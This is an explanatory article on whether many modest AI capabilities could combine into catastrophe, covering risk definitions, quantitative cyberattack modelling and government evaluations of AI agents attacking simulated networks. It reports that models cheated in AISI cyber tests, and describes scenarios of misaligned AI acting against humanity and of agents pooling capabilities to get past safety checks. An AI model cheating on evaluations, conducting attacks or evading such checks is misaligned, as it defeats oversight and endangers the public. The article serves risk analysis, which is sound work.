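# Whether many modest AI capabilities could add up to catastrophe

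## What the claim says and what it denies

Cumulative risk is the idea that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe without a decisive capability, meaning one that is enough by itself to cause or enable a catastrophe. Several AI capabilities, each too weak to do severe harm alone, could do it together, and several separate harms could add up in the same way. Many other arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe rest on a decisive capability, such as an intelligence far beyond any human's or a unique skill at designing weapons.

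Suppose one AI system writes emails convincing enough to get attackers into the computer networks of electricity companies. Another reads the manuals for old control equipment and explains how to shut it down. A third times a few hundred of these break-ins to take effect on the same night. Writing persuasively, reading manuals and keeping a schedule are ordinary office skills. None of the three systems could black out a country alone, but together they might. A blackout is much less severe than the collapse of civilisation, and a large part of the dispute is about how much harm such combinations could do.

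A capability is "modest" in this sense if it is not enough to cause a catastrophe by itself. A system could outperform every living chemist at some tasks and still count as modest. Someone can believe that disaster could happen without a superintelligent machine and still share the older worry that such a machine would be extremely dangerous.

### Basic terms

A capability is something an AI system can do with the tools and access it has. A harm is damage to people or to the institutions they depend on. One often occurs without the other. A system that can write malicious code hurts nobody until someone runs the code, and automation can put people out of work without any dangerous capability.

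Uplift is how much AI raises the success, scale or harm of an activity compared with doing it without AI. If one fraud in a hundred succeeds without AI and three in a hundred succeed with it, the uplift in success is threefold. An impressive capability may give very little uplift, for instance when it only gives a criminal information he could have found in a library.

"Catastrophe" has a looser and a stricter sense. In the looser sense, a global catastrophic risk is one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, a definition that Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Kaj Sotala (2018) adds a threshold of ten million deaths.

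An existential catastrophe is far worse, because it is permanent. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but in a 2019 talk Ord described two others: a "world in ruins", where civilisation has collapsed and can never recover, and a "world in chains", under a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds a climate so damaged that the Earth can support only a much smaller population from then on. By these definitions, a war that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. An argument that modest AI capabilities could cause a catastrophe therefore does not by itself show that they could cause an existential one.

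### The view it opposes

The novelist Samuel Butler raised the possibility of a single dominating machine in 1863, and the mathematician Irving J. Good worried about "ultraintelligent machines" in the 1960s. Bostrom gave this fear its modern form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which introduced the "decisive strategic advantage", a level of technological and other advantages that would let an AI achieve complete world domination. An AI with this advantage and the wrong goals could do as it liked with humanity.

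Domination is a demanding standard that depends on the era. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. An AI that wiped out humanity and perished in the same attack would have caused a catastrophe without ever holding a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

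Ord supplies the other half of the opposing view. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh quotes him as taking a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" that is bad in total. She combines this with Bostrom's stories of superintelligent machines pursuing destructive goals and calls the result the decisive hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, existential risk from superintelligence is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that lead to human extinction or irreversible decline.

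This is probably too narrow a reading of Ord. Convergence Analysis collects passages in which he allows for slow disasters. He writes that the danger with climate change may be that people alive now lock in an end that comes much later, and he dates such a catastrophe to the point of no return. Ord seems to use "decisive" to mean settled, which doesn't require a sudden event. A long accumulation of damage could count as decisive if recovery became impossible at some point.

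One of the definitions that Greaves considers does without even the moment. Let $V$ be the value of humanity's future, and let $E[V, p_t]$ be its expected value given the objective chances at time $t$. An existential catastrophe occurs between times $t_1$ and $t_2$ if

$$E[V, p_{t_1}] - E[V, p_{t_2}] > \alpha \left( E[V, p_{t_1}] - E[V, p^{X}_{t_1}] \right)$$

where $p^{X}_{t_1}$ stands for the chances at $t_1$ adjusted to the supposition that humanity goes immediately but painlessly extinct, and $\alpha$ is a large fraction. The bracket on the right is everything humanity stands to lose. Greaves leaves $\alpha$ vague on purpose and suggests that 90% or 50% would both be reasonable. Now take $\alpha$ as 50% and imagine fourteen setbacks in a row, each of which destroys 5% of the value that remains. About 49% is left at the end. No single setback comes anywhere near the threshold, yet an existential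 catastrophe has occurred between the first and the last. Nothing in the concept, then, forces a catastrophe to be one event. Whether the world could really supply fourteen such setbacks without recovering in between is a factual question that no definition can answer.

A decisive event also differs from a decisive capability. Kasirzadeh's contrast is between sudden and gradual disasters, while cumulative risk is about the capabilities that combine to cause one. A pandemic that criminals engineered with five middling AI tools would be sudden, even though no decisive capability was involved. Conversely, one vastly superior system might take control so gradually that nobody could say when it happened. Evidence that a disaster could be gradual therefore doesn't necessarily show that modest capabilities could cause it.

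### How the alternative developed

Sotala's 2018 work was an early attempt to look beyond the single story in which a research group builds a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. One objection to that story is that its many specific parts are unlikely to all come true. Sotala accepted the objection and replied with disjunctive scenarios, which take the form "A or B or C", where any one of them would be bad enough. Even if each is unlikely, it can be likely that at least one will happen.

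Sotala uses the term "crucial capability" for a skill that would let an AI do major damage, and he concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. An AI with such skills could be dangerous without surpassing humans at everything. Sotala writes in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter that the 2018 post summarises, that these capabilities could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task, to full superintelligence. He also suggests that many different combinations of capabilities, some still unknown, could be as dangerous as superintelligence.

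Sotala also defines a "major strategic advantage" as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". This is less than an AI would need for world domination, but he gives reasons why it might act without waiting for more. In one scenario, many developers build AI systems that have goals unlike ours and are not enormously capable. Each system has a poor chance against humanity, but its chance would be even worse if it waited and a stronger rival acted first. The systems therefore act early, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

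Sotala mostly keeps the requirement for a decisive capability but lowers how powerful it must be. A skill at biological warfare that could kill ten million people without help from other skills would still be decisive, even if it weren't enough to rule the world. Arguments about harms that are individually small came later. In 2022 Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen wrote about current and near-term AI as a potential contributor to existential risk, and two philosophers have since developed fuller versions of the argument.

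In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Kasirzadeh proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions from AI build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. She supports it with systems analysis, the study of how disturbances spread through connected parts, and with an imagined crisis in 2040.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) argues that separate "harm factors", such as cyberattacks and disinformation, could interact to cause much more harm than the sum of their separate effects, and that the result could eventually be existential. Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve investigation, and assumes a world that no single actor dominates and that contains no AI with unlimited appetites.

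### Two readings of "no single decisive capability"

The claim that danger depends on no single decisive capability has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that no capability is sufficient alone. The strong reading adds that no capability is necessary either, so the danger would remain if any one were taken away.

A vault whose only door has three locks, each with its own key, shows the difference between the two readings. No key opens the door alone, so the weak reading holds. But taking away any one key keeps the vault shut, so the strong reading fails. The same is true of a chain of required steps, because every step is indispensable.

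Suppose a building has two doors with two locks on each. Keys A and B open the front door, and keys C and D open the back. Again, no single key is enough, but this time a burglar who holds all four and loses one can still get in through the other door, so the strong reading holds. Guards can still shut both doors by taking one key from each pair, which four of the six ways to confiscate two keys would do. If both doors open onto a corridor with a locked gate at the end, the gate key is indispensable and only the weak reading holds. Real routes to harm may well share a requirement like the gate key, perhaps a scarce material or a skilled human accomplice, and counting routes without looking for one exaggerates the danger.

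In Sotala's "A or B or C", each route is sufficient for disaster, and none is necessary because there are others. This structure does not satisfy the weak reading at all. An argument that there are many routes to disaster therefore does not establish that modest parts could combine to cause one, or vice versa.

Kasirzadeh clearly holds the weak reading, because in her scenario no single application of AI is an immediate existential threat. Bales leans towards the strong one, since the harms on his list need not all come about as long as enough of them do. But he deliberately does not require that interaction between harms make the difference between catastrophe and no catastrophe, so his definition still allows for cases where one harm would have been enough by itself. Both philosophers argue from mechanisms and imagined cases, but the strong reading is a claim about how many independent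 routes to catastrophe exist, and supporting it requires something closer to a count.

The choice of reading affects whether a safeguard would work. Developers can make what Karnofsky (2024) calls if-then commitments, under which a particular capability triggers particular safeguards. Guarding one well-chosen capability in this way could stop a chain, but it would not remove a danger of the strong kind.

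Whether a capability is sufficient also depends on the state of the world. It should count as sufficient only if it would have been enough in a society that the other capabilities and harms had not already weakened. Otherwise, the last disruption to a society already about to collapse would count as sufficient, some capability would be decisive in every catastrophe, and the weak reading would be false by definition. Even under this test, the answer varies with a society's defences. Sotala points out that how much skill at biological attack counts as dangerous depends on how good the world is at biological defence, and that a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with no superhuman ability.

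### Three kinds of combination

Capabilities and harms can combine in at least three ways, and each needs its own evidence.

Modest improvements can combine within one project when it requires several steps and AI raises the odds of success at more than one of them. The project succeeds only if every required step does, so small improvements multiply, but one step that stays nearly impossible can keep the overall odds low. A single system may help at every stage, and the person in charge may still do much of the work by hand.

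Limited AI agents (systems that pursue tasks over many actions with little supervision) can also work together by dividing a job, checking one another's results or sharing what they find. Whether the group can do something that none of its members can do alone depends on how well they communicate and how often they spread one another's mistakes. Twenty copies of a system may be no better than one if they all fail at the same point.

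Harms can interact in society without a project or team behind them. In one of Bales's examples, inequality may leave people more open to disinformation, even if no one intends this. The people who contribute to these harms may never have heard of one another. The outcome depends on whether society's resilience, its capacity to absorb a shock, respond and recover, wears down faster than people can restore it.

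A single case can involve all three. In the blackout example, several AI systems cooperate as agents on the steps of one project, and the blackout hits a country that other troubles may already have weakened. Each link still has to be established separately. Good evidence that AI helps with the steps of an attack does little to show whether a society would recover from it, and an unworkable plan would fail even against a society in serious decline.

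## How small gains multiply along a chain of steps

When a project needs several steps to go right, as the blackout does, modest AI help at each step can greatly raise the chance that the whole project succeeds. The size of the increase depends on the number of steps and on how likely each was to work without the help.

### The product rule

Let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the steps of a task, all of them necessary. The chance that the task succeeds is

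$$P(\text{success}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times \dots \times P(s_n \mid s_1, \dots, s_{n-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is the chance that a step works once all the earlier steps have worked. The rule is exact in this form because it follows from the definition of conditional probability, and it doesn't require the steps to be independent.

Suppose a task has 32 steps, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$. The chance of completing the whole task is $p^{32}$, which is about 3% if $p$ is 90%, 19% if $p$ is 95% and 72% if $p$ is 99%. Raising $p$ from 90% to 99% would look like a modest improvement to someone testing single steps, but it makes completing the task more than twenty times as likely.

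The effect is large only when the chain is long. Over three steps, the same improvement from 90% to 99% per step raises overall success from 73% to 97%, which is useful but not dramatic.

Harm depends on more than the success of one attempt. For a crime that many people commit, the expected harm per year is

$$H = N \times a \times p \times h$$

where $N$ is the number of people or groups who try, $a$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ is the average harm when it does. If 100 groups each make ten attempts, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs a million dollars, the expected loss is \$50 million. Now let AI raise all four numbers by 30%. There are 130 groups making 13 attempts each, 6.5% of them succeed, and a success costs \$1.3 million. The loss comes to about \$143 million, or 2.9 times as much, since $1.3^4 \approx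 2.86$.

One of the four numbers, the chance of success, cannot exceed 100%. An 80% chance therefore cannot rise by 30%, while a 5% chance can do so several times. Large multiples are easiest to reach by improving attempts that used to fail nearly every time, or by increasing the number of attempts.

### Estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) puts estimates into this formula for nine kinds of attack. The project came from SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risk. The scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, with data theft, ransomware and infrastructure sabotage in between. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), supports modelling whole scenarios on the grounds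 that a capability may be of little concern alone but of real concern when combined with another. This reasoning is very close to the idea of cumulative risk.

Murray and colleagues calculated each attack's chance of success by splitting it into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public framework that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. They kept only the tactics whose failure would ruin the attack, treated each as either working or not, and multiplied their probabilities of success. They started with a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, then asked how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). They did this for two levels of AI, one matching the best systems of late 2025 and the other able to solve both benchmarks reliably.

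No data connect a benchmark score to the success of real crimes, so the numbers had to come from judgement. The team ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to supply 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

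The ransomware scenario allows a comparison between human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps also multiply, so in some cases the humans expected an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did. If the humans were right, the estimates for the other eight scenarios probably understate the danger, though the evidence for this comes from only nine volunteers.

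In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. The risk from amateur phishing rose the most. Estimated risk was even higher for an AI that had mastered both benchmarks.

The two exceptions were espionage by top-level state hackers and ransomware against large firms, where the estimated risk fell. One explanation is that a mediocre assistant slows experts down and sometimes misleads them. The other is that the procedure was flawed. Some of the original estimates had a long tail of very high values, which pulls up an average, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. This lowers the average even if nothing about the crime has changed. Murray and colleagues think both effects were at work, so the results don't establish that AI makes spies less dangerous.

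None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario. A factor that was crucial in one scenario was often unimportant in another, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Across the scenarios, then, AI seems to help attackers in several ways, but a single factor could still account for most of the increase within any one scenario. None of the results is as neat as the example in which four numbers each rise by 30%.

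The nine models are not evidence that gains multiply, because the researchers built multiplication into them. The models contribute a structured guess about which factors AI raises. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The harm in the models is ordinary economic loss. Three times as much ransomware would be very bad for its victims, but it would not be a global catastrophe. The team says it should model rare, extreme losses separately.

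### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Tests in which an AI carries out a long sequence of steps by itself give better evidence about chaining. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't cover breaking in.

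*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results on this test for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released a year and a half later, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens, which takes money but no skill, brought gains of up to 59%.

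A rough estimate of how much the models improved at single steps assumes that all steps are equally hard and that a run ends at its first failure. An average of 1.7 steps then corresponds to a reliability of about 63% per step, and 9.8 steps to about 91%. The chance of finishing all 32 would have risen from less than one in a million to about 5%. Neither assumption is quite true, since steps differ in difficulty and a run can also end because the budget runs out, but the estimate illustrates how steeply the chance of success can rise before anyone has seen a complete run.

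The first complete success came in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps with the larger budget. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which each test a single skill.

The model completed all 32 steps three times in ten, whereas putting that 73% into the product rule gives a chance of about one in 24,000. Most steps in the simulated attack must have been easier for the model than an expert puzzle, or it recovered from mistakes. Multiplying benchmark scores is therefore a poor way to predict performance on long tasks, and here it would have been far too reassuring.

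Scores on isolated tasks can also hide differences between models. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of one set of easier puzzles, about the same as several rivals, yet none of those rivals had finished the long attack. Compounding would explain this, because slight advantages that barely show on one puzzle add up over 32 steps. But the scores alone aren't enough to tell this apart from another explanation, that carrying out a long plan is a separate skill that involves remembering what has been tried, noticing dead ends and backing out of them.

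By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version solved all six of the longest isolated tasks every time, though each would take a human expert at least eight hours. It finished the 32-step attack in only 6 of 10 runs. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with AISI's American counterpart, reported that the best models finished the attack in 6 and 7 of 10 runs, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished it once. The table gives the per-step reliability that would produce each result if all 32 steps were equally hard.

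| Model | Runs finished | Reliability per step |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 93% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 96% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 98% |
| Best model in the joint test | 7 of 10 | 99% |

With only ten runs, the true rates could easily differ a good deal from these. But if they are about right, a difference of six percentage points per step separates a model that usually fails from one that usually succeeds.

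### Results from autumn 2026

The 32-step network was weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. AISI has since built harder networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, covers the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no planted path. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost \$168.

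The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. In July AISI also reported cheating by models in all of its tests of cyber capability, which is a wider reason for caution. Even so, two models succeeded in all 23 completed runs, far beyond GPT-4o's 1.7 steps.

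A jump from no successes to success on every attempt can come from compounding, because $p^{32}$ climbs steeply as $p$ approaches 100%. The models may also have acquired a new ability. Constantin reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. If one such ability made the difference, the result looks more like the removal of a single obstacle than the effect of many small gains. Success rates for each step, before and after the jump, would help show which explanation is right.

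Tests by the security company Irregular point to more uneven progress. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once. On scenarios that require carrying out a whole attack, from planning to completion, it averaged 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 59% is not directly comparable with the 20 of 22, since solving a challenge once is easier than achieving a high average success rate. In a third set of tests, on real software and hardware, neither model solved any top-grade challenge.

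### Bottlenecks

A product of probabilities is never larger than its smallest factor, so if one step works once in a thousand tries, the whole project succeeds at most once in a thousand tries, however much the other steps improve.

If a project has ten steps, nine of which work half the time and one of which works once in a thousand tries, it succeeds about twice in a million attempts. If AI raises the success rate of each of the nine easier steps to 90%, the project succeeds roughly four times in ten thousand, about two hundred times as often. Success is still rare, so the objection holds as long as the hardest step remains that unlikely to work.

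The earlier gains still matter, though, if something later raises the bottleneck to 50%. The project would then succeed 19% of the time, compared with one time in a thousand if the other nine steps had stayed at 50%. Improvements to the other steps can therefore make almost no visible difference for years, then determine how bad the outcome is when the hard step becomes easier. The simulated experts in the study by Murray and colleagues described something similar for attacks on large infrastructure. They thought that AI in 2025 could not yet help much with the most sophisticated part, but that a system that had mastered the benchmarks probably could.

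Economists have a model with the same structure. In 1993 Michael Kremer published his O-ring theory, which takes its name from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Many products lose most of their value if a single task goes wrong. Leaving out capital and some constants, Kremer's formula for output is

$$y = A \prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the quality of the work on task $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $A$ is the value of a perfect product. The benefit from improving task $i$ is

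$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial q_i} = A \prod_{j \neq i} q_j$$

which grows with the quality of all the other tasks. Good work is worth most next to other good work, and very little next to a task that almost always fails. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work together and why modest differences in skill can go with large differences in income.

Applied to crime, the formula suggests that AI help with one step adds most, in absolute terms, for groups that already do the other steps well. But beginners have more weak steps for AI to improve, so their total gain could be larger. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether stronger or weaker attackers gained more.

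More recently, the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb applied the O-ring model to automation by AI. In their version, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker spends the time saved on the rest and does those better. This partly answers the bottleneck objection. A group that no longer has to write its own emails or search through manuals can put all its people and money into the step where it used to fail, so AI may help the group complete that step even if it can't assist with it directly.

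How much this helps depends on the bottleneck. More time helps with a difficult piece of engineering, but it probably does little for a group that needs a material it can't buy or a trusted insider it can't recruit. For these bottlenecks, the objection may be nearly decisive, and AI progress on the other steps makes less difference than one would expect from test scores.

### Steps that differ, depend on one another or allow another try

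Assuming that all steps are equally hard simplifies the arithmetic, but real steps vary in difficulty. In the best run reported in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the model completed 22 of the 32 steps. Those steps are more than two thirds of the total, but they would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. By these figures, each of the last ten steps takes an expert about three times as long, on average, as each of the first 22. Mythos Preview, which finished 3 runs in 10, completed an average of 22 steps, compared with the 18 or so expected if all steps were equally hard. Its failures seem to have come late, where the work was harder. The reliabilities in the table are therefore averages over easy and hard steps, and a model could gain a lot by improving at only a few steps.

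Dependence between steps matters more, and it usually means that simple multiplication underestimates an attacker's chances. Suppose each step of a 32-step attack works 99% of the time against the half of companies with weak defences, and 81% of the time against the other half. The average is 90%, and multiplying 90% by itself for 32 steps gives a 3% chance of success. But about 36% of attacks would succeed, nearly all of them against the weak half. Early success makes later success more likely because it suggests that the target is weak. The product rule accounts for this when it is applied correctly, using the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded.

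Murray and colleagues simplified the problem by asking their experts for the chance of each step given only the one before it. This loses no information if an attacker can reach a step only by succeeding at all the previous ones, but real attacks don't always follow a fixed order. They also treated each step as either a success or a failure, although an attacker may get through one step clumsily and leave traces that cause trouble later.

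Gains along a chain also depend on whether AI improves the steps together. If each ability advanced separately, the slowest would usually limit progress on a long chain. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that skill at cyberattacks is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in areas such as programming and working autonomously. Such improvements are likely to improve performance on many steps at once, which makes progress across a whole chain more plausible than if developers had to work on each skill separately.

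Retries can change the result even more. If a step works 90% of the time and the attacker can try it twice, both tries fail 1% of the time, assuming they are independent. Allowing one retry at every step raises the 32-step chain's chance of success from 3% to 72%. Repeating the whole chain also helps, but far less efficiently. At 3% per attempt, the attacker needs about twenty full attempts for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

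AI makes it easy to retry a failed step, though retrying is easier in AISI's simulations than in real life. AISI notes that its 32-step network doesn't penalize models for actions that would set off security alarms. In a company with alert staff, a failed try might be the last, because it reveals the intrusion. And a retry helps only where chance played a part in the failure. A model that doesn't understand a piece of equipment will probably misunderstand it again.

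### Defenders improve too

None of the nine SaferAI models includes a response by defenders, so the estimates show what would happen if attackers improved and defenders did not. Murray and colleagues justify the omission by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster, and they suggest adding defence in later work.

The product rule helps defenders as well as attackers. A defender who lowers an attacker's reliability from 95% back to 90% at each of 32 steps cuts overall success from 19% to 3%. Many small precautions can together stop most attacks, even if none would stop an attack alone. Defenders can also block a step completely by repairing the flaw it relies on, and the chain then fails unless the attacker finds a way around.

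Attackers can often find a way around an obstacle. If ten independent routes each have a 3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 26%. Defenders therefore do best to concentrate on bottlenecks, the steps that many routes share.

AI can help to find such steps. In the summer of 2026, engineers at AISI used several models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform. For less than £150, one model found that an ordinary user could reach other people's work and data by chaining five independent steps. The engineers thought a routine review would have been unlikely to find this. An attacker who found the same chain could have used it to break in. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from this skill depends largely on who looks first and how quickly the owners fix what they find. Tests on unattended networks provide no evidence about either.

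Expected harm also depends on who can access capable models. The best models are usually available only through their developers, who can refuse dangerous requests, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without supervision. In July 2026 AISI put recent open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in cyber capability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A shorter delay gives more groups a given ability sooner and leaves defenders less time to prepare. It raises $N$ in the formula for expected harm even if the best AI makes no progress.

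### The last missing step

Even if small gains multiply, a critic can say that one capability still makes the difference. Suppose attackers can already do every step of an attack but one, and a new AI system supplies the missing step. Because the attack was impossible without it, the new capability looks decisive, and "many modest capabilities" looks like a roundabout description of the situation just before a dangerous one arrives.

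Which AI capability arrives last is often an accident of history. If a harm requires skills A, B and C, and they arrive in that order, it becomes possible when C arrives. In the reverse order, it would become possible when A arrives, even though the skills are the same. Arriving last is therefore not a reason to attribute the harm entirely to one skill.

A method that avoids this is the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, which Murray and colleagues use to divide an increase in risk among its causes. One imagines adding the causes one at a time in every possible order, notes how much each adds when its turn comes, and takes the average:

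$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ f(\text{causes before } i, \text{ and } i) - f(\text{causes before } i) \right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of causes and $f$ is the outcome that any set of them produces. Three skills that do nothing until all are present can be added in six orders. Each skill comes last in two of them, so each gets a third of the credit.

SaferAI's version takes $f$ to be the logarithm of total risk. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the order makes no difference. As long as every factor rises, each factor's share is the logarithm of its own increase divided by the sum of the logarithms. When four factors each rise by 30%, each gets a quarter. If instead the number of attackers doubles, attempts rise by 10%, the chance of success triples and the harm per success rises by 20%, total risk grows almost eightfold. The chance of success gets 53%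 of the credit, the number of attackers 33%, harm 9% and attempts 5%.

This answers the claim that the last step must deserve all the credit, but the logarithmic version fails when a factor starts at zero, because no multiple of zero is positive. The critic describes exactly this situation, a step that nobody could do before. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with entirely new kinds of attack, for which the original numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero. The general formula still works in such cases, as the example of three skills shows, but someone has to decide what counts as a cause and what as background.

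Much of the dispute depends on that choice. If competent people could always do A and B without AI, then C is the only AI capability involved, and AI's whole effect is attributed to it. When the resulting harm is catastrophic, C is decisive in the ordinary sense and the critic is right. But if A and B also came from AI, C would have achieved nothing without them, and it is a mistake to call C decisive just because it came last. In real cases, AI will often make some steps possible and others only easier.

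How the blame is divided also doesn't affect how to prevent the harm. Withholding C stops the attack even if C deserves only a third of the blame, and withholding A would stop it equally well. It makes sense to guard whichever is easiest to control, which may not be the one that came last.

One model can now supply the entire chain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, which by OpenAI's definition means it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold treats finding and exploiting flaws as one capability, which seems reasonable for a system that does both itself. Many small gains may have produced that ability, but an attacker who has the model no longer needs to assemble the steps. The ability still isn't decisive unless the break-ins it makes possible would be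 enough to cause a catastrophe, and taking over one company's simulated network falls far short of that.

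## How limited agents can do more together

People without a single model that can carry out a whole attack could divide the work among several weaker agents. Whether this works depends partly on how capabilities combine, which is a question of logic, and partly on how well real agents cooperate.

### Safe parts and unsafe wholes

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. The proof uses rules that need several capabilities at once. In Spera's harmless example, an assistant that books trips to Paris can find the best price only if it has the traveller's profile, a flight search and a hotel search.

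The closure of a set $A$ of capabilities, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$, is the set reached by starting with $A$, applying every rule whose requirements the current set meets, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. $A$ counts as safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

The smallest example has three capabilities, $u$, $v$ and $f$, and one rule, that $u$ and $v$ together give $f$. Only $f$ is forbidden. Then

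$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u\}) = \{u\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{v\}) = \{v\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u, v\}) = \{u, v, f\}$$

An agent with only $u$ passes the safety check, and so does an agent with only $v$. If they pool what they have, they reach $f$.

Checking each agent more carefully would not help, since neither has a flaw to find. Mapping one-to-one links, where one capability is enough by itself to give another, would not help either, because neither $u$ nor $v$ is enough by itself to give $f$. If all rules had this one-to-one form, any capability that two agents could reach together would already be within reach of one of them alone, and separate checks would be sufficient. Checking the agents two at a time would catch Spera's example but miss a rule that needs three capabilities held by three different agents.

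Spera concedes that the mathematics is old. Logicians worked out the same structure in the 1970s, and security researchers have spent decades studying how users can combine permissions that are harmless separately. The proof shows that dangerous combinations can exist, but not that they are common. It also doesn't show that they are catastrophic, because it would be the same if $f$ were only the ability to read a colleague's calendar.

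Rules that need several capabilities seem to be common in ordinary work. Spera found them in about 43% of 900 recorded tasks in which an AI used several tools, though the tasks were not dangerous. The framework leaves out defence. Within it, adding a capability can never take another away, so an agent that watched the others and blocked them would make no difference. It also treats each capability as either present or absent, whereas real agents often succeed only some of the time.

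The number of combinations to check grows much faster than the number of capabilities. From $n$ capabilities one can choose

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

different sets of size $k$. Twenty capabilities give 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and forty give 780 pairs and 9,880 triples. Most of these do nothing of interest. But if one triple in a thousand were harmful, someone checking 20 capabilities would have about one harmful triple to find, and someone checking 40 would have about ten. A computer can search this many sets quickly if it has a list of the rules. The difficulty is that nobody has a complete list, and a rule that nobody has thought of will not be on it.

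Spera's theorem doesn't estimate how often such combinations occur. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) looked for them among real add-ons for AI agents. An automatic scan flagged 22% of the pairs in which each add-on had passed inspection on its own. Human reviewers audited a sample and upheld about one flag in five.

### Patchwork AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Most AI safety work assumes that it will arrive as a single system from one developer, who can test it before release. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that it may first appear as a patchwork AGI, a network of limited agents that together have a general ability no single agent has.

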